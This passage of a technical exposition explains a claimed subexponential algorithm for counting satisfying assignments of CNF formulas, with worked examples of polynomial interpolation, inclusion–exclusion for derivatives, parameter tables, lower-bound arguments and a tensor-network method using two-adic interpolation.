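| 1 | 01, 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The sum of the products is 14. The method saves no work in a case this small, because it goes through eight group assignments for each of three values of s, or 24 in all, while the four variables have only 16 assignments.

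The sum, 14, is not the number of satisfying assignments of any formula here. A clause polynomial is certain to equal 0 or 1 only if its inputs are 0 or 1, but s can be 2. When x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, the second clause polynomial equals 2. The two assignments with these values, one for each value of x₄, each add 2 to the sum. Ten other assignments add 1 each.

What makes 14 useful is that it is a value of H. Suppose that the original formula is

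(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃),

and that the algorithm replaces x₁ in the second clause with x₁ + Tx₂. At T = 1 this mixture is s. The three assignments of x₁ and x₂ that satisfy the first clause are 10, 01 and 11, and for these the second group's totals are 4, 2 + 2T and 4 + 2T. Therefore

H(T) = 10 + 4T,

so H(1) = 14 and H(0) = 10. The formula does have ten satisfying assignments, if we include x₄.

A second evaluation point is enough to recover this count. At T = −1 the measurement is the mixture x₁ − x₂, which can be −1, 0 or 1, and the same procedure gives H(−1) = 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. H is a straight line in this example, so H(0) is halfway between H(−1) = 6 and H(1) = 14, which is 10.

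The weight of x₁ in the mixture is 1 at every value of T, so the algorithm never removes the second clause's dependence on x₁. Instead, it adds another variable until the clause depends on a sum that is one of the first group's measurements.

Dias and Lima checked by computer that values of this kind determine the count. They took 30 random 3-CNF formulas with four to seven variables, replaced the variables with random integer mixtures, and computed H at enough points to reconstruct it. At almost every point, some clause polynomials had values other than 0 and 1. For one seven-variable formula, this happened 12,039 times over 25 points. H(0) still equaled the number of satisfying assignments in all 30 cases. They computed H by exhaustive search, so the experiment tested the reconstruction but not the division into groups.

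### Why each point needs its own design

In the example, x₁ + x₂ works as a measurement only at T = 1. At T = 1.1, the second clause depends on x₁ + 1.1x₂, which can be 1 or 1.1 when x₁ + x₂ is 1, so knowing x₁ + x₂ is no longer enough.

The same happens in general. For a fixed set of groups and measurements, the design condition is a list of linear equations in the weights of the mixtures. The weights are polynomials in T, so both sides of each equation are too. If the equations held for all T close to an evaluation point, they would hold at infinitely many values, and therefore at every value, including T = 0. But at T = 0 each mixture is the original variable, so the measurements would have to determine every variable that appears in a clause of another group. For a hard formula, this would take a number of measurements proportional to n, and trying all their values would amount to an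 exhaustive search over a fixed fraction of the variables.

A design therefore makes H quick to compute at the design's own point, but not at nearby points. This also means the algorithm cannot estimate the derivatives of H by moving T slightly, and has to compute them another way.

The designs are hard to construct because the mixtures have to fit all of them. The algorithm can choose new groups and measurements at every point, but each occurrence of a variable has only one mixture, whose weights are polynomials of degree at most R. If R were as large as |X|, one could choose the mixture freely at every point, because a polynomial of degree |X| can take any values at T = 0 and at |X| other points. With a much smaller R, the mixture's values at a few points determine its values at all the others.

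Dias and Lima derive a restriction on groups with a single measurement. If clauses outside the group contain two of its variables, and the algorithm cuts neither link, then both clauses must depend on multiples of the same weighted sum. This requires a certain polynomial of degree at most 2R in the mixtures' weights to be 0. The polynomial equals 1 at T = 0, so it is 0 at no more than 2R points. For large n these are a small part of X, so the same two variables could not share a measurement in this way at the majority of points. How far the restriction extends to groups with several measurements is an open question.

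Section 2.7 of OpenAI's paper constructs designs that meet all these requirements for formulas in which each variable occurs at most three times. Dias and Lima regard this as the main technical part of the paper. The design condition applies to every clause, so any link between groups that the algorithm does not cut has to pass through a measurement, and the limits on the measurements bound the amount of computation. The construction therefore does not need to cut a minimum number of links at each point, so the method also works for formulas whose variables do not split into separate groups.

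### The sizes of the parameters

The construction achieves the sizes in the table, up to constant factors. The last column illustrates the scale for a formula with n = 2^(10^10) variables, setting those factors to 1 and using natural logarithms. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameter choices that for any formula with fewer variables than this, the interpolation algorithm is an exhaustive search.

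| Quantity | Size | For n = 2^(10^10) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups, r | √log n / (log log n)² | 160 |
| Number of evaluation points, \|X\| | log n / log log n | 310 million |
| Degree of the weights in the mixtures, R | √log n | 83,000 |
| Measurements per variable are at most 2ε, with ε | 1/(r log n) | 9 × 10^−13 |
| Sum of absolute weights in a measurement, D | at most (2n)^(1/128) | at most about 2^78,000,000 |

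The number of groups, r, must grow without limit for the algorithm to refute ETH. Searching one group can take 2^(2n/r) steps, so with a fixed r the exponent would remain a fixed fraction of n. In the table's example, 2n/r is about 0.012n. Smaller groups are faster to search, but more clauses then link different groups, and the algorithm needs more cuts or measurements to handle them. Making r larger would also gain little, because computing the derivatives already has an exponent of the same order as n/r. The number of groups grows extremely slowly. The limit of 2n/r on group size has no effect until r exceeds 2, and with constant factors of 1 that happens only when n has about 25,000 digits.

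Using more evaluation points reduces the number of derivatives needed at each point, which is about 3nR/|X|. The time for the additional points hardly matters, because doubling |X| at most doubles the number of evaluations, while the work at each point is exponential in something close to n/r. The construction limits |X|, because every new point adds another design that the same mixtures have to fit.

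A larger R would make this easier. Each weight has R + 1 coefficients, and its value at T = 0 fixes only one of them, so a higher degree gives more freedom in choosing the mixtures and lets the algorithm cut each link at more points. But it also raises the degree of H, and therefore the number of derivatives needed. This number depends on R and |X| only through the ratio R/|X|. For n = 2^(10^10), the ratio is about 1/3,700, and the algorithm needs about n/1,200 derivatives at each point.

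The number of measurements is under similar pressure from both sides. With more of them, the mixtures have more sums to choose from and the design condition is easier to meet. However, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of measurements. If each one can take about n^(1/128) values, there are about

2^((εn log₂ n)/64)

combinations, which is more than 2^n once ε is greater than 64/log₂ n. The value of ε therefore has to shrink faster than 1/log n, and the additional factor of r in its denominator brings the exponent down to the order of n/r, the same as for the search through a group.

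This leaves very few measurements, about one for every 560 billion variables in the table's example. In a random formula, a fixed fraction of the variables have links to other groups that the algorithm cannot cut, and each of these variables must be in at least one measurement. The average measurement must therefore combine at least on the order of r log n variables.

That requires a large enough D. The weights are integers, so a measurement with k variables has a D of at least k. A large D also allows unequal weights, and it adds fewer combinations of measurement values than additional measurements do. Doubling the number of measurements squares the number of combinations, whereas doubling D only about doubles the number of values each measurement can take. D can therefore be as large as a small power of n. In the table's example, setting D to its upper limit gives about 2^(0.00014n) combinations,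 far fewer than the 2^(0.012n) assignments of a group of the largest size.

However, (2n)^(1/128) reaches 2 only at n = 2^127, or about 10^38. For any smaller n, a measurement within this limit could contain only one variable, so even the sum x₁ + x₂ from the four-variable example would exceed the limit.

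## Recovering the count and adding up the running time

The algorithm uses the designs to compute H at the evaluation points. The count is H(0), which the algorithm cannot compute the same way because the variables do not split into groups at T = 0. It instead uses the results at the evaluation points to find H(0) by interpolation, which reconstructs a polynomial from partial information about it.

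Lagrange interpolation, the simplest kind, uses only the polynomial's values. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and d + 1 determine a polynomial of degree at most d. *Solving Restricted Versions of #SAT Faster than 2^m* (2026) uses this in a reduction that counts the assignments that satisfy the most clauses of a formula. The reduction counts the satisfying assignments of d + 1 modified formulas, treats the counts as values of one polynomial of degree at most d, and recovers its coefficients in polynomial time.

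OpenAI's algorithm has far too few evaluation points for this, so it uses Hermite interpolation, which makes up for the missing points with derivatives (the slope H′, the slope's rate of change H″, and so on).

### A cubic from two points

Suppose that H has degree at most 3, and that the algorithm knows its value and slope at T = 1 and T = 2:

H(1) = 6, H′(1) = 0, H(2) = 10, H′(2) = 9.

Only one such polynomial fits these four numbers. If there were two, their difference would have value 0 and slope 0 at both points, so it would be divisible by (T − 1)²(T − 2)². That product has degree 4, so a difference of degree at most 3 has to be 0 everywhere. The polynomial is T³ − 3T + 8, so H(0) is 8.

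The algorithm needs only H(0), and it can skip the other coefficients. For every polynomial of degree at most 3,

H(0) = −4 · H(1) − 4 · H′(1) + 5 · H(2) − 2 · H′(2).

With the numbers above, the formula gives −4 · 6 − 4 · 0 + 5 · 10 − 2 · 9 = 8. It only needs checking on 1, T, T² and T³, since every cubic is a combination of them. For T², the values at the two points are 1 and 4 and the slopes are 2 and 4, so the right-hand side is −4 − 8 + 20 − 8 = 0, which is the value of T² at T = 0.

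The multipliers −4, −4, 5 and −2 depend on the two points but not on H. In general, the algorithm finds the multipliers in polynomial time by solving a system of linear equations, one for each power of T. It can then reuse them for every formula with the same parameters.

Exact fractions avoid small errors in the data, which the multipliers would magnify. An error of 0.1 in each of the four numbers could change the result by as much as 1.5, enough to turn a count of 8 into 9.

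### How many derivatives the algorithm needs

If the algorithm knows H and its first q derivatives at each of the |X| evaluation points, it has |X|(q + 1) numbers. H has degree at most 3nR, and therefore at most 3nR + 1 coefficients, so

q = 3nR/|X|,

rounded up, is enough.

Evaluation points and derivatives can replace each other in any proportion. With one point, the algorithm would need 3nR derivatives there, which is more than the number of variables. With 3nR + 1 points, it would need no derivatives, but the construction cannot provide nearly that many designs.

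### Derivatives at a point where the groups separate

Derivatives are harder to compute than values, as the formula F = (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) shows when the mixture (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃ replaces x₂ in the second clause. At T = 1 the variables split into the groups {1, 2} and {3}, which gives H(1) = 3. Given the slope, −2, the algorithm could go back one unit along the line to find H(0) = 5. But the mixture changes at the rate x₃ − x₂, which involves a variable from each group, so computing the slope links the groups again.

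Dias and Lima describe the solution as inclusion–exclusion over sets of at most q variables. It starts by writing T as t + s, where t is the evaluation point and s is the distance from it. Every mixture then has a part that does not contain s, which is its value at t, and a part in which every term contains s. In the example, the mixture is

x₃ + s(x₃ − x₂).

The part without s fits the design at t, but the part with s does not, so the algorithm gives that part its own variables, y₁ to yₙ. The mixture becomes x₃ + s(y₃ − y₂). Once y₁ to yₙ are fixed, the part with s no longer depends on the formula's variables. The groups then separate exactly as they do at t, so the algorithm can go through the measurement values, search each group and multiply the totals. The totals are now polynomials in s instead of numbers, and the algorithm drops every power of s above the q-th, because the first q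 derivatives do not depend on those powers.

This gives the right result only if each y equals the corresponding x. Trying all 2^n settings of the y's would defeat the purpose, but settings with at most q ones are enough. Each y comes with at least one factor of s, so a term with more than q of them contains a power of s that the algorithm drops. What is left is a polynomial in the y's whose terms each contain at most q different variables. (Higher powers of a variable make no difference, because y² = y when y is 0 or 1.)

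Inclusion–exclusion finds the coefficients of such a polynomial from its values. Write f(2) for the value when y₂ is 1 and the other y's are 0, f(2,3) for the value when y₂ and y₃ are both 1, and f( ) for the value when all of them are 0. Then

- the coefficient of y₂ is f(2) − f( )
- the coefficient of y₂y₃ is f(2,3) − f(2) − f(3) + f( ).

For a set S of variables, the coefficient combines 2^|S| values, one for each subset of S. When each y equals its x again, the term for S contributes only to assignments in which every variable in S is true. The algorithm therefore computes one restricted sum for every set S of at most q variables and every subset U of S. In this sum, the y's are 1 on U and 0 elsewhere, and x runs only over assignments in which all of S is true. A set of j variables has 2^j subsets, so the number of restricted sums is

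∑ 2^j · (n choose j), for j from 0 to q.

For the example, one derivative is enough, so S is empty or contains a single variable, which gives seven sums. The two sums for x₁ cancel because y₁ does not appear in any mixture. The table shows the other five.

| Variable fixed at 1 | Values of the y's | Total of group {1, 2} | Total of group {3} | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | all 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
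| x₂ | y₂ = 1, the others 0 | 2 | 1 − s | 2 − 2s |
| x₂ | all 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| x₃ | y₃ = 1, the others 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| x₃ | all 0 | 3 | 1 | −3 |

Each row is a product of two separate group totals, and the contributions add up to 3 − 2s, which is H(1 + s). The algorithm reads off the value of H at 1, which is 3, and its slope there, which is −2. In general, the coefficient of s^j is the j-th derivative of H at 1 divided by j!, so multiplying by j! gives the derivative.

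Seven sums are no improvement for a formula with only eight assignments. With 100 variables and q = 5, there are about 2.5 billion restricted sums, compared with about 10^30 assignments, but each sum still requires a search through the groups.

### Why polynomial space is enough

The algorithm goes through the evaluation points, the sets S and their subsets one at a time, as it does with the measurement values and the group assignments. As soon as it has computed a derivative, it multiplies the derivative by the right multiplier, adds the result to a running total for H(0), and discards the derivative. Each running total is a polynomial in s with at most q + 1 coefficients.

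The numbers do not become too long either. For each assignment, the algorithm multiplies a number of clause polynomials proportional to n. If each factor has polynomially many digits, so does the product, and the sum of at most 2^n such products is at most n binary digits longer than the largest of them. The computation takes a huge number of steps, but each step can reuse the same memory.

### The cost at one evaluation point

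For every restricted sum, the algorithm goes through all combinations of measurement values, and for every combination it searches all the groups. The numbers of repetitions therefore multiply. In the formula that Dias and Lima give, the cost at one point is, up to polynomial factors,

[∑ 2^j · (n choose j), for j from 0 to q] · (2D + 1)^(2εn) · 2^(2n/r).

The sum in brackets counts the derivative data, (2D + 1)^(2εn) bounds the number of combinations of measurement values, and 2^(2n/r) is the number of assignments of a group of the largest size. Searching r groups instead of one multiplies the running time by r, and repeating everything at each evaluation point multiplies it by |X|. Both r and |X| are smaller than log n, so the polynomial factors cover them, as well as the additional work of multiplying polynomials in s.

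Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the product into a sum of exponents. For the measurement values and the group search, they are

2εn · log₂(2D + 1) and 2n/r.

The derivative data take one more step. The number of sets of j variables is at most (en/j)^j, where e is about 2.718. Including the subsets, each term of the sum is therefore at most (2en/j)^j. This bound increases with j, so for q up to n the whole sum is at most q + 1 times (2en/q)^q. Its exponent is at most

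q · log₂(2en/q),

plus a negligible log₂(q + 1). Since q is 3nR/|X|, the fraction n/q is |X|/(3R), and the exponent is of order

n · (R/|X|) · log(|X|/R).

The logarithm accounts for the number of ways to choose the q variables. It makes the exponent for the derivative data larger than q by a factor that grows as q becomes a smaller fraction of n.

### Balancing the exponents

With R of order √log n and |X| of order log n / log log n, the ratio R/|X| is of order

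log log n / √log n.

The logarithm of |X|/R is about half of log log n. Multiplying the two gives an exponent of order n(log log n)²/√log n for the derivative data.

For the measurement values, D is at most (2n)^(1/128), so log₂(2D + 1) is at most of order log n. The value of ε is about 1/(r log n), which cancels this logarithm and leaves an exponent of order n/r. The group search has an exponent of 2n/r. Since r is about √log n / (log log n)², both exponents are also at most of order

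n(log log n)²/√log n.

Adding three terms of this order changes only the hidden constant, so the running time at one point and the total over all points are both 2^O(n(log log n)²/√log n).

The next table breaks down the work for the example of n = 2^(10^10) variables, again with constant factors of 1 and natural logarithms in the parameters.

| Part of the work | Exponent | For n = 2^(10^10) |
|---|---|---|
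| Derivative data | q · log₂(2en/q) | 0.0104n |
| Measurement values | 2εn · log₂(2D + 1) | 0.00014n |
| Group search | 2n/r | 0.0123n |

The idealised total is about 0.023n, nearly all of it from the derivatives and the groups. With the constants in OpenAI's paper, the algorithm is still an exhaustive search at this size, because the threshold is far higher. Majdoddin gives the more exact figure from Szeider's calculation as 2^(1.09 · 10^10) variables.

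In the clause-product form, n in these formulas is the number of variables after copying. The parity form leads to the same balance.

### When the parameters do not fit

All the exponents have to shrink relative to n. If even one stays a fixed fraction of n, the running time is exponential, however small the others are. The table lists some parameter changes that would make the running time exponential or worse.

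| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| r stays at 160 for all n | The group search keeps an exponent of n/80 |
| ε is 1/log₂ n instead of about 1/(r log n) | The measurement values keep an exponent of about n/64 |
| D is n^(log₂ n) instead of a small power of n | The exponent for the measurement values grows faster than n |
| R equals \|X\| | q is 3n, and the derivative data have an exponent of about 1.585n |

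An algorithm with r fixed at 160 would have an exponent close to n/80 for every clause width k, which would be enough to refute SETH. But ETH could still be true with a δ below 1/80.

The number 1.585 in the last row is log₂ 3. Once q is n or more, the algorithm has to go through every set S of variables and every subset U of S. Each variable can be in U, in S but not in U, or outside S, so there are 3^n such pairs. The derivative data alone would then take more work than trying all 2^n assignments.

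Other changes do little harm. Doubling R roughly doubles the exponent for the derivative data, which affects only the hidden constant. D could be n^100 without changing the order of the bound, because only log D enters the exponent.

The parameters also fail to fit when n is too small. For a million variables, with natural logarithms and constant factors of 1, log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.63. This gives

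- r = 3.72 / 6.89, or about 0.5
- |X| = 13.8 / 2.63, or about 5.3
- R = √13.8, or about 3.7
- 3R/|X|, or about 2.1.

The number of groups is less than one, and the limit of 2n/r on their size is about 3.7 million variables, more than the formula has. A single group would contain every variable, so searching it would be an exhaustive search. The number of derivatives per point is about 2.1 million, also more than the number of variables, which brings the number of restricted sums to 3^n.

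The ratio 3R/|X| falls very slowly as the number of variables grows. It equals 3 log log n / √log n, and it must fall below about 0.23 before the derivative data take less time than an exhaustive search. If the constant factors are 1, this happens when n has about 7,000 digits.

### How far the balance could improve

A better construction might achieve smaller exponents with the same method, but Dias and Lima prove that there is a limit to how much the clause-product form can improve. Their argument applies Hermite interpolation to a second polynomial. In each occurrence's mixture, the original variable has weight 1 at T = 0 and weight 0 wherever the algorithm cuts the link. Let G(T) be the product of these weights over all occurrences. Its degree is at most the number of occurrences times R, the same bound as for H. The interpolation formula that recovers H(0) must therefore also recover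 G(0) = 1.

If more than q of the weights are 0 at some evaluation point, then G and its first q derivatives are all 0 there. This cannot happen at every evaluation point, because the formula would then compute G(0) from zeros alone and give G(0) = 0. So there is at least one point where at most q occurrences lose their original variable. If the algorithm computes fewer derivatives, it can cut fewer links at that point and needs larger groups or more measurements to compensate.

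This makes the method expensive even for very easy formulas. Take the chain

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ …

If one variable is false, all later ones must be false too. A satisfying assignment is therefore a row of true variables followed by a row of false ones, so there are exactly n + 1 satisfying assignments. Dividing the chain into groups of at most g variables leaves at least n/g − 1 links between groups. At this point the algorithm cuts at most q of them. Each of the others involves a group with measurements, and such a group can have at most 2g links, because a variable occurs at most twice in the chain.

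So at least one of the group size, the number of measurements and q must be at least about n^(1/3). The running time is exponential in each of these numbers, so it is at least 2^(c · n^(1/3)) for some constant c > 0. For a chain of a million variables, Dias and Lima calculate a minimum of 2^80 steps, although a simple program could count the assignments in about a million.

For random 3-CNF formulas with more than three clauses per variable, the same argument gives a lower limit of 2^(c√n) on the running time. This is far below the running time of OpenAI's construction, and nobody knows where between the two the best possible running time lies. The limits assume that the algorithm searches each group by trying all its assignments, as OpenAI's does.

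The argument does not cover the parity form, because the variables there occur so often across the checks that the degree of G can be far above O(nR). The interpolation is exact only up to that degree, so the formula may not return G(0) = 1. The tensor-network method also avoids the limits, since it recovers the count only modulo a power of two and uses a different expansion in place of inclusion–exclusion.

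## The tensor-network method behind the stated bound

The sharper exponents in Theorem 1.1 are n log log n/√log n in general and n/√log n at bounded density. The method in Appendix D of OpenAI's paper reaches them by turning the formula into a tensor network, a collection of small tables that share variables. Like the interpolation algorithm, it introduces a parameter T and recovers the value at T = 0 from values at other points, but it calculates modulo powers of two and splits the problem repeatedly instead of once.

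### Multiplying tables and summing variables away

A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of indices. A clause with three variables gives a table with 2³ = 8 entries. The entry for the one setting that violates the clause is 0, and the other seven are 1. Two tables share an index if their clauses share a variable. Each assignment selects one entry from every table. As with the clause polynomials, multiplying these entries and summing the products over all assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments.

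Contracting the network means computing this sum by multiplying tables and summing variables away, usually one at a time. In the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), the first clause has this table:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

No other clause contains x₁, so we can sum it out by adding the two rows. This leaves the table (1, 2) for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, because one value of x₁ satisfies the clause if x₂ is false and both do if x₂ is true. Summing x₃ out of the second clause also leaves (1, 2). Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding the results gives 1 · 1 + 2 · 2 = 5, the number of satisfying assignments.

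In a longer chain of such clauses, summing away x₁, x₂ and x₃ in turn leaves the table (1, 2), then (2, 3), then (3, 5). Each table has only two entries, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the chain.

### Why plain contraction fails on hard formulas

To sum away a variable, the method first multiplies all the tables that contain it. Summing then leaves a single table with an index for every other variable in those tables. If x occurs in four clauses with eight different neighbours, removing it creates a table with 2⁸ = 256 entries, and later steps can create much larger ones. The table sizes depend on the order in which variables are removed, and the treewidth of the formula measures how small the best order can keep them.

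To define treewidth, we arrange sets of variables, called bags, in a tree. Any two variables that share a clause must appear together in at least one bag, and the bags containing a given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. For a chain, the bags {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃} and so on give a width of 1. According to *Tensor Contraction with ZX Calculus, a Graph-Theoretic Approach* (2026), finding the best contraction order is equivalent to finding the treewidth. For true-or-false variables and a treewidth of w, the largest step takes on the order of 2^(w+1) operations.

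Dias and Lima prove that a random 3-CNF formula with n variables and more than three clauses per variable almost certainly has treewidth at least cn, for some constant c > 0. Their proof uses the fact that, in a formula of treewidth w, removing some set of at most w + 1 variables leaves separate parts that each contain at most half of the variables. If the removed set is small, the parts can be combined into two sides that each have at least roughly a third of the variables. At least a third of the clauses cross any such division, and each crossing clause must contain a removed variable. A small set of variables does not occur in that many clauses, so the removed set must contain a fixed fraction of all the variables. Plain contraction therefore needs tables with 2^(cn) entries.

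The growth is visible in standard test formulas with about 4.26 clauses per variable. Using a common rule for choosing the order, Dias and Lima found widths of about 0.68n, with averages of 34 for 50 variables and 171 for 250. These are upper bounds on the treewidth, since a better order may exist. For 50 variables, contraction in this order needs tables with at least 2^34 entries. This is far below the 2^50 assignments an exhaustive search would check, but the exponent still grows in proportion to n.

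The order of contraction can help only a little in a network where every pair of K tables shares the same number of variables. Any contraction that combines tables two at a time must at some point produce a table made from between a third and two thirds of the original tables. This table's indices are the variables it shares with the remaining tables, which come from at least (K/3)(2K/3) = 2K²/9 pairs. There are about K²/2 pairs in total, so the table has at least about 4/9 of all the variables as indices. Majdoddin gives the same fraction for large K.

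These limits apply to methods that contract the original network step by step. Some networks allow a shortcut. For example, if one table contains only zeros, the result is 0 regardless of the treewidth. The method in Appendix D avoids the large tables for every network by replacing the contraction with a sum over many smaller contractions.

### Turning the formula into a network

Theorem D.1, which underlies the bound, requires every index to belong to exactly two tables. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) describes such a tensor network as a graph whose vertices are the tables and whose edges are true-or-false variables. A formula variable that occurs in several clauses becomes several edges that meet at an equality table, whose entries are 1 where all its edges have the same value and 0 otherwise.

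The two-clause formula has four edges, one for each occurrence of a variable, so it has 16 settings. The equality table for x₂ makes the product 0 for the eight settings in which its two edges differ. Of the other eight, five satisfy both clauses, so the contraction is again 5.

Appendix D represents each variable with d ≥ 3 occurrences as a tree of three-index equality tables, because a single table would need d indices, which could be in the thousands. The tree has 2d − 3 edges. Appendix D then inserts another equality table in the middle of every edge, so that the tables divide into two classes with edges only between them, as the theorem requires. This doubles the number of edges without changing the contraction. For a 3-CNF formula in which every variable occurs at least three times, the network has 12m − 6n edges, or about 45 per variable at 4.26 clauses per variable.

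For a network whose number of edges is at most a constant times s, Theorem D.1 gives a deterministic algorithm that computes the contraction modulo a power of two in time

2^O(s/√log s),

up to polynomial factors, and in polynomial space. The power of two can have an exponent proportional to s. Since the count is at most 2^n, working modulo 2^(n+1) gives it exactly.

The theorem also allows tables with up to about s^(9/10) indices, which would have far too many entries to store. The algorithm only needs to compute any single entry on demand in time 2^O(s^(9/10)), which is negligible compared with the total running time. The recursion relies on computing entries this way because it creates new tables of this kind.

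### One level of the recursion

Each call of the algorithm receives a network with M edges and a precision p, and returns the contraction modulo 2^p. If M is at most about s/√log s, it adds up the products for all 2^M settings directly. Otherwise it goes through these steps:

1. It divides the network into 64 groups and introduces a parameter T. The contraction becomes a polynomial F(T), and F(0) is the number that the call has to return.
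2. At each of a set of nonzero integer points t, it expands the connections between the groups into a sum of terms and discards every term divisible by a certain power of two.
3. Each remaining term is a product of contractions of separate, smaller networks. The algorithm calls itself on each of them, multiplies the results, and adds up the terms.
4. From the values and derivatives of F at all the points, it recovers F(0) modulo 2^p.

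Each smaller network has at most 3/32 as many edges as the one it came from, so the recursion is shallow. For a random formula at the standard test density with log₂ s = 10^10, six levels are enough to reach networks that the algorithm can sum directly.

The division into groups does not have to follow weak links in the formula. A hard formula has many connections between any 64 groups. Separating them exactly by summing over both values of each cut edge would double the number of terms with every cut, so cutting cM edges would produce 2^(cM) terms. Appendix D reduces the work by using an expansion in which most terms are divisible by such a high power of two that they cannot affect the answer.

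### Interpolation modulo powers of two

The two-adic valuation of an integer is the number of times it can be divided by 2. It is 0 for odd numbers, 1 for 6 and 2 for 12. Two-adic Hermite interpolation recovers a value of a polynomial from other values and derivatives that the algorithm knows only modulo powers of two. The valuations of the multipliers determine how many binary digits of each number the algorithm needs.

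For the cubic T³ − 3T + 8 from the previous section, the formula was

H(0) = −4 · H(1) − 4 · H′(1) + 5 · H(2) − 2 · H′(2).

To find H(0) modulo 16, we need H(1) and H′(1) only modulo 4, because the multiplier −4 turns any multiple of 4 into a multiple of 16. Similarly, we need H′(2) only modulo 8, but we need H(2) modulo 16. The remainders are H(1) = 2, H′(1) = 0, H′(2) = 1 and H(2) = 10. The formula gives −8 − 0 + 50 − 2 = 40, which is 8 modulo 16, the correct value.

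With the points 1 and 3 instead, the formula for a cubic is

H(0) = H(3) − (9 · H′(1) + 3 · H′(3))/4.

The division by 4 loses two binary digits, so finding H(0) modulo 16 now requires the derivatives modulo 64. The loss occurs because the two points differ by an even number. Among any three integers, at least two differ by an even number, so an algorithm with many integer points always incurs such losses.

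Appendix D limits the losses by treating points differently according to their valuations, which affect the number of derivatives at each point. Each point t also has its own precision p_t, equal to the required precision p plus enough extra digits to make up for the divisions. The recovery formula is valid only if the divisions leave no fractions. The appendix introduces T through a Cauchy kernel, a set of fractions whose denominators are differences of numbers. It then writes T as t + αz, for a suitable factor α and a new variable z, and proves that the powers of two in these denominators cancel.

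The algorithm also has to find the coefficients of polynomials in z without losing digits. For this it needs values of z whose pairwise differences are all odd, but at most two integers can satisfy this, so it uses a larger number system. For example, adding a number ω with ω² + ω + 1 = 0 gives four suitable points, 0, 1, ω and 1 + ω, because the difference of any two is invertible modulo every power of two. Larger extensions provide more points. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, which extends the proof part by part to other number systems, uses an extension with at least s⁴ points, more than the recursion needs.

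### Where the saving comes from

The expansion at a point t uses mode variables, each with a positive integer weight. The total weight of a term is the sum of its variables' weights, each multiplied by the power of that variable in the term. The higher the total weight, the higher the power of two that divides the term. Terms whose total weight exceeds p_t are 0 at the algorithm's precision, so it can leave them out.

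Suppose that there is one mode variable of each weight and that the limit is 4. The possible terms correspond to the ways of writing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as sums of positive integers, and there are 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 12 of them. The number of such sums grows much more slowly than an exponential function. With N mode variables of each weight and a limit of p_t, the natural logarithm of the number of terms is at most about

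2π√(N · p_t/6).

The square root makes the method fast. Dias and Lima compared this estimate with exact counts. For N = 2 and a limit of 200, the exact number of terms is about 2^64, and its logarithm is 87% of the estimate. Without the limit, just choosing which of the 400 mode variables with weights up to 200 to include would give 2^400 combinations.

In the algorithm, both N and p_t depend on a number D_t that halves each time the valuation of t rises by one. There are N = 6M/D_t mode variables of each weight, and the largest part of the precision p_t is 24M · D_t/u, where u is the number of different valuations that the call uses. A larger D_t means more digits but fewer mode variables. In the product, D_t cancels:

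N · p_t/6 = (M/D_t) · (24M · D_t/u) = 24M²/u.

The number of terms is therefore 2^O(M/√u) at every point. In the first call, u is a fixed fraction of log s, so the exponent is of order M/√log s. The √log n in Theorem 1.1 is, up to a constant, the square root of the number of valuations. More valuations would reduce the exponent further but would require larger points, because a nonzero integer with valuation i has absolute value at least 2^i.

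### Adding up the levels

For each term, the algorithm makes separate calls on smaller networks. The running times of these calls add up, but the number of terms at one level multiplies the work at the next, so the exponents of successive levels add up.

The first level contributes an exponent of order M/√log s. At the next level, M is at most 3/32 as large. Deeper calls also use fewer valuations, which raises their exponents somewhat, but the drop in M outweighs this. The contributions shrink by a roughly constant factor from level to level, and Dias and Lima calculate that all the deeper levels together add only about 15% to the first. The direct sums at the end have at most about s/√log s edges and therefore at most 2^O(s/√log s) settings. If the first network has O(s) edges, the whole recursion takes

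2^O(s/√log s)

steps, up to polynomial factors. The number of interpolation points and the arithmetic do not change this order.

Like the interpolation algorithm, the recursion needs only polynomial space, because it handles the smaller contractions one at a time and recomputes table entries when it needs them again. Plain contraction has to store tables with 2^(cn) entries.

### From networks to formulas

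The two bounds in Theorem 1.1 now differ only in the size of the network. For formulas of bounded density, both the number of clauses and the number of edges are proportional to n. Setting s to a constant times n gives

2^O(n/√log n).

If the density grows with n, the network grows too. Appendix D builds it directly from the clauses as long as m is at most n⌈log₂⌈log₂ n⌉⌉. For a 3-CNF formula this means at most about 12n log₂ log₂ n edges, and for any fixed k the number is still of order n log log n. Because log s is at least log n, the running time is

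2^O(n log log n/√log n).

Denser formulas need sparsification and parity checks. If ε is 1/log n, sparsification leaves each variable in at most a fixed power of log n clauses, so a binary number identifying one of these clauses has O(log log n) digits. Majdoddin traces the log log n in Anthropic's general bound to these numbers, and notes that OpenAI's method uses the same parity tests in the general case. Each sparsified formula gives O(n log log n) edges, so the recursion again gives the stated bound. As in the parity form, there are too few sparsified formulas to affect the bound's order.

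### Comparison with the interpolation algorithm

The tensor-network method removes both factors of log log n from the exponent for formulas of bounded density, and one of the two for general formulas. With n = 2^(10^10) variables and natural logarithms, (log log n)² is about 513, so removing both factors makes a large difference if one ignores the hidden constants.

| | Interpolation algorithm, clause-product form | Tensor-network method |
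|---|---|---|
| Exponent at bounded density | n(log log n)²/√log n | n/√log n |
| Division into groups | Once, into a slowly growing number of groups | Repeatedly, into 64 groups |
| Work near each point | Inclusion–exclusion over sets of variables | Sum over combinations of mode variables |
| Recovery at T = 0 | Exact, for every polynomial up to a given degree | Modulo a power of two, under conditions on fractions |

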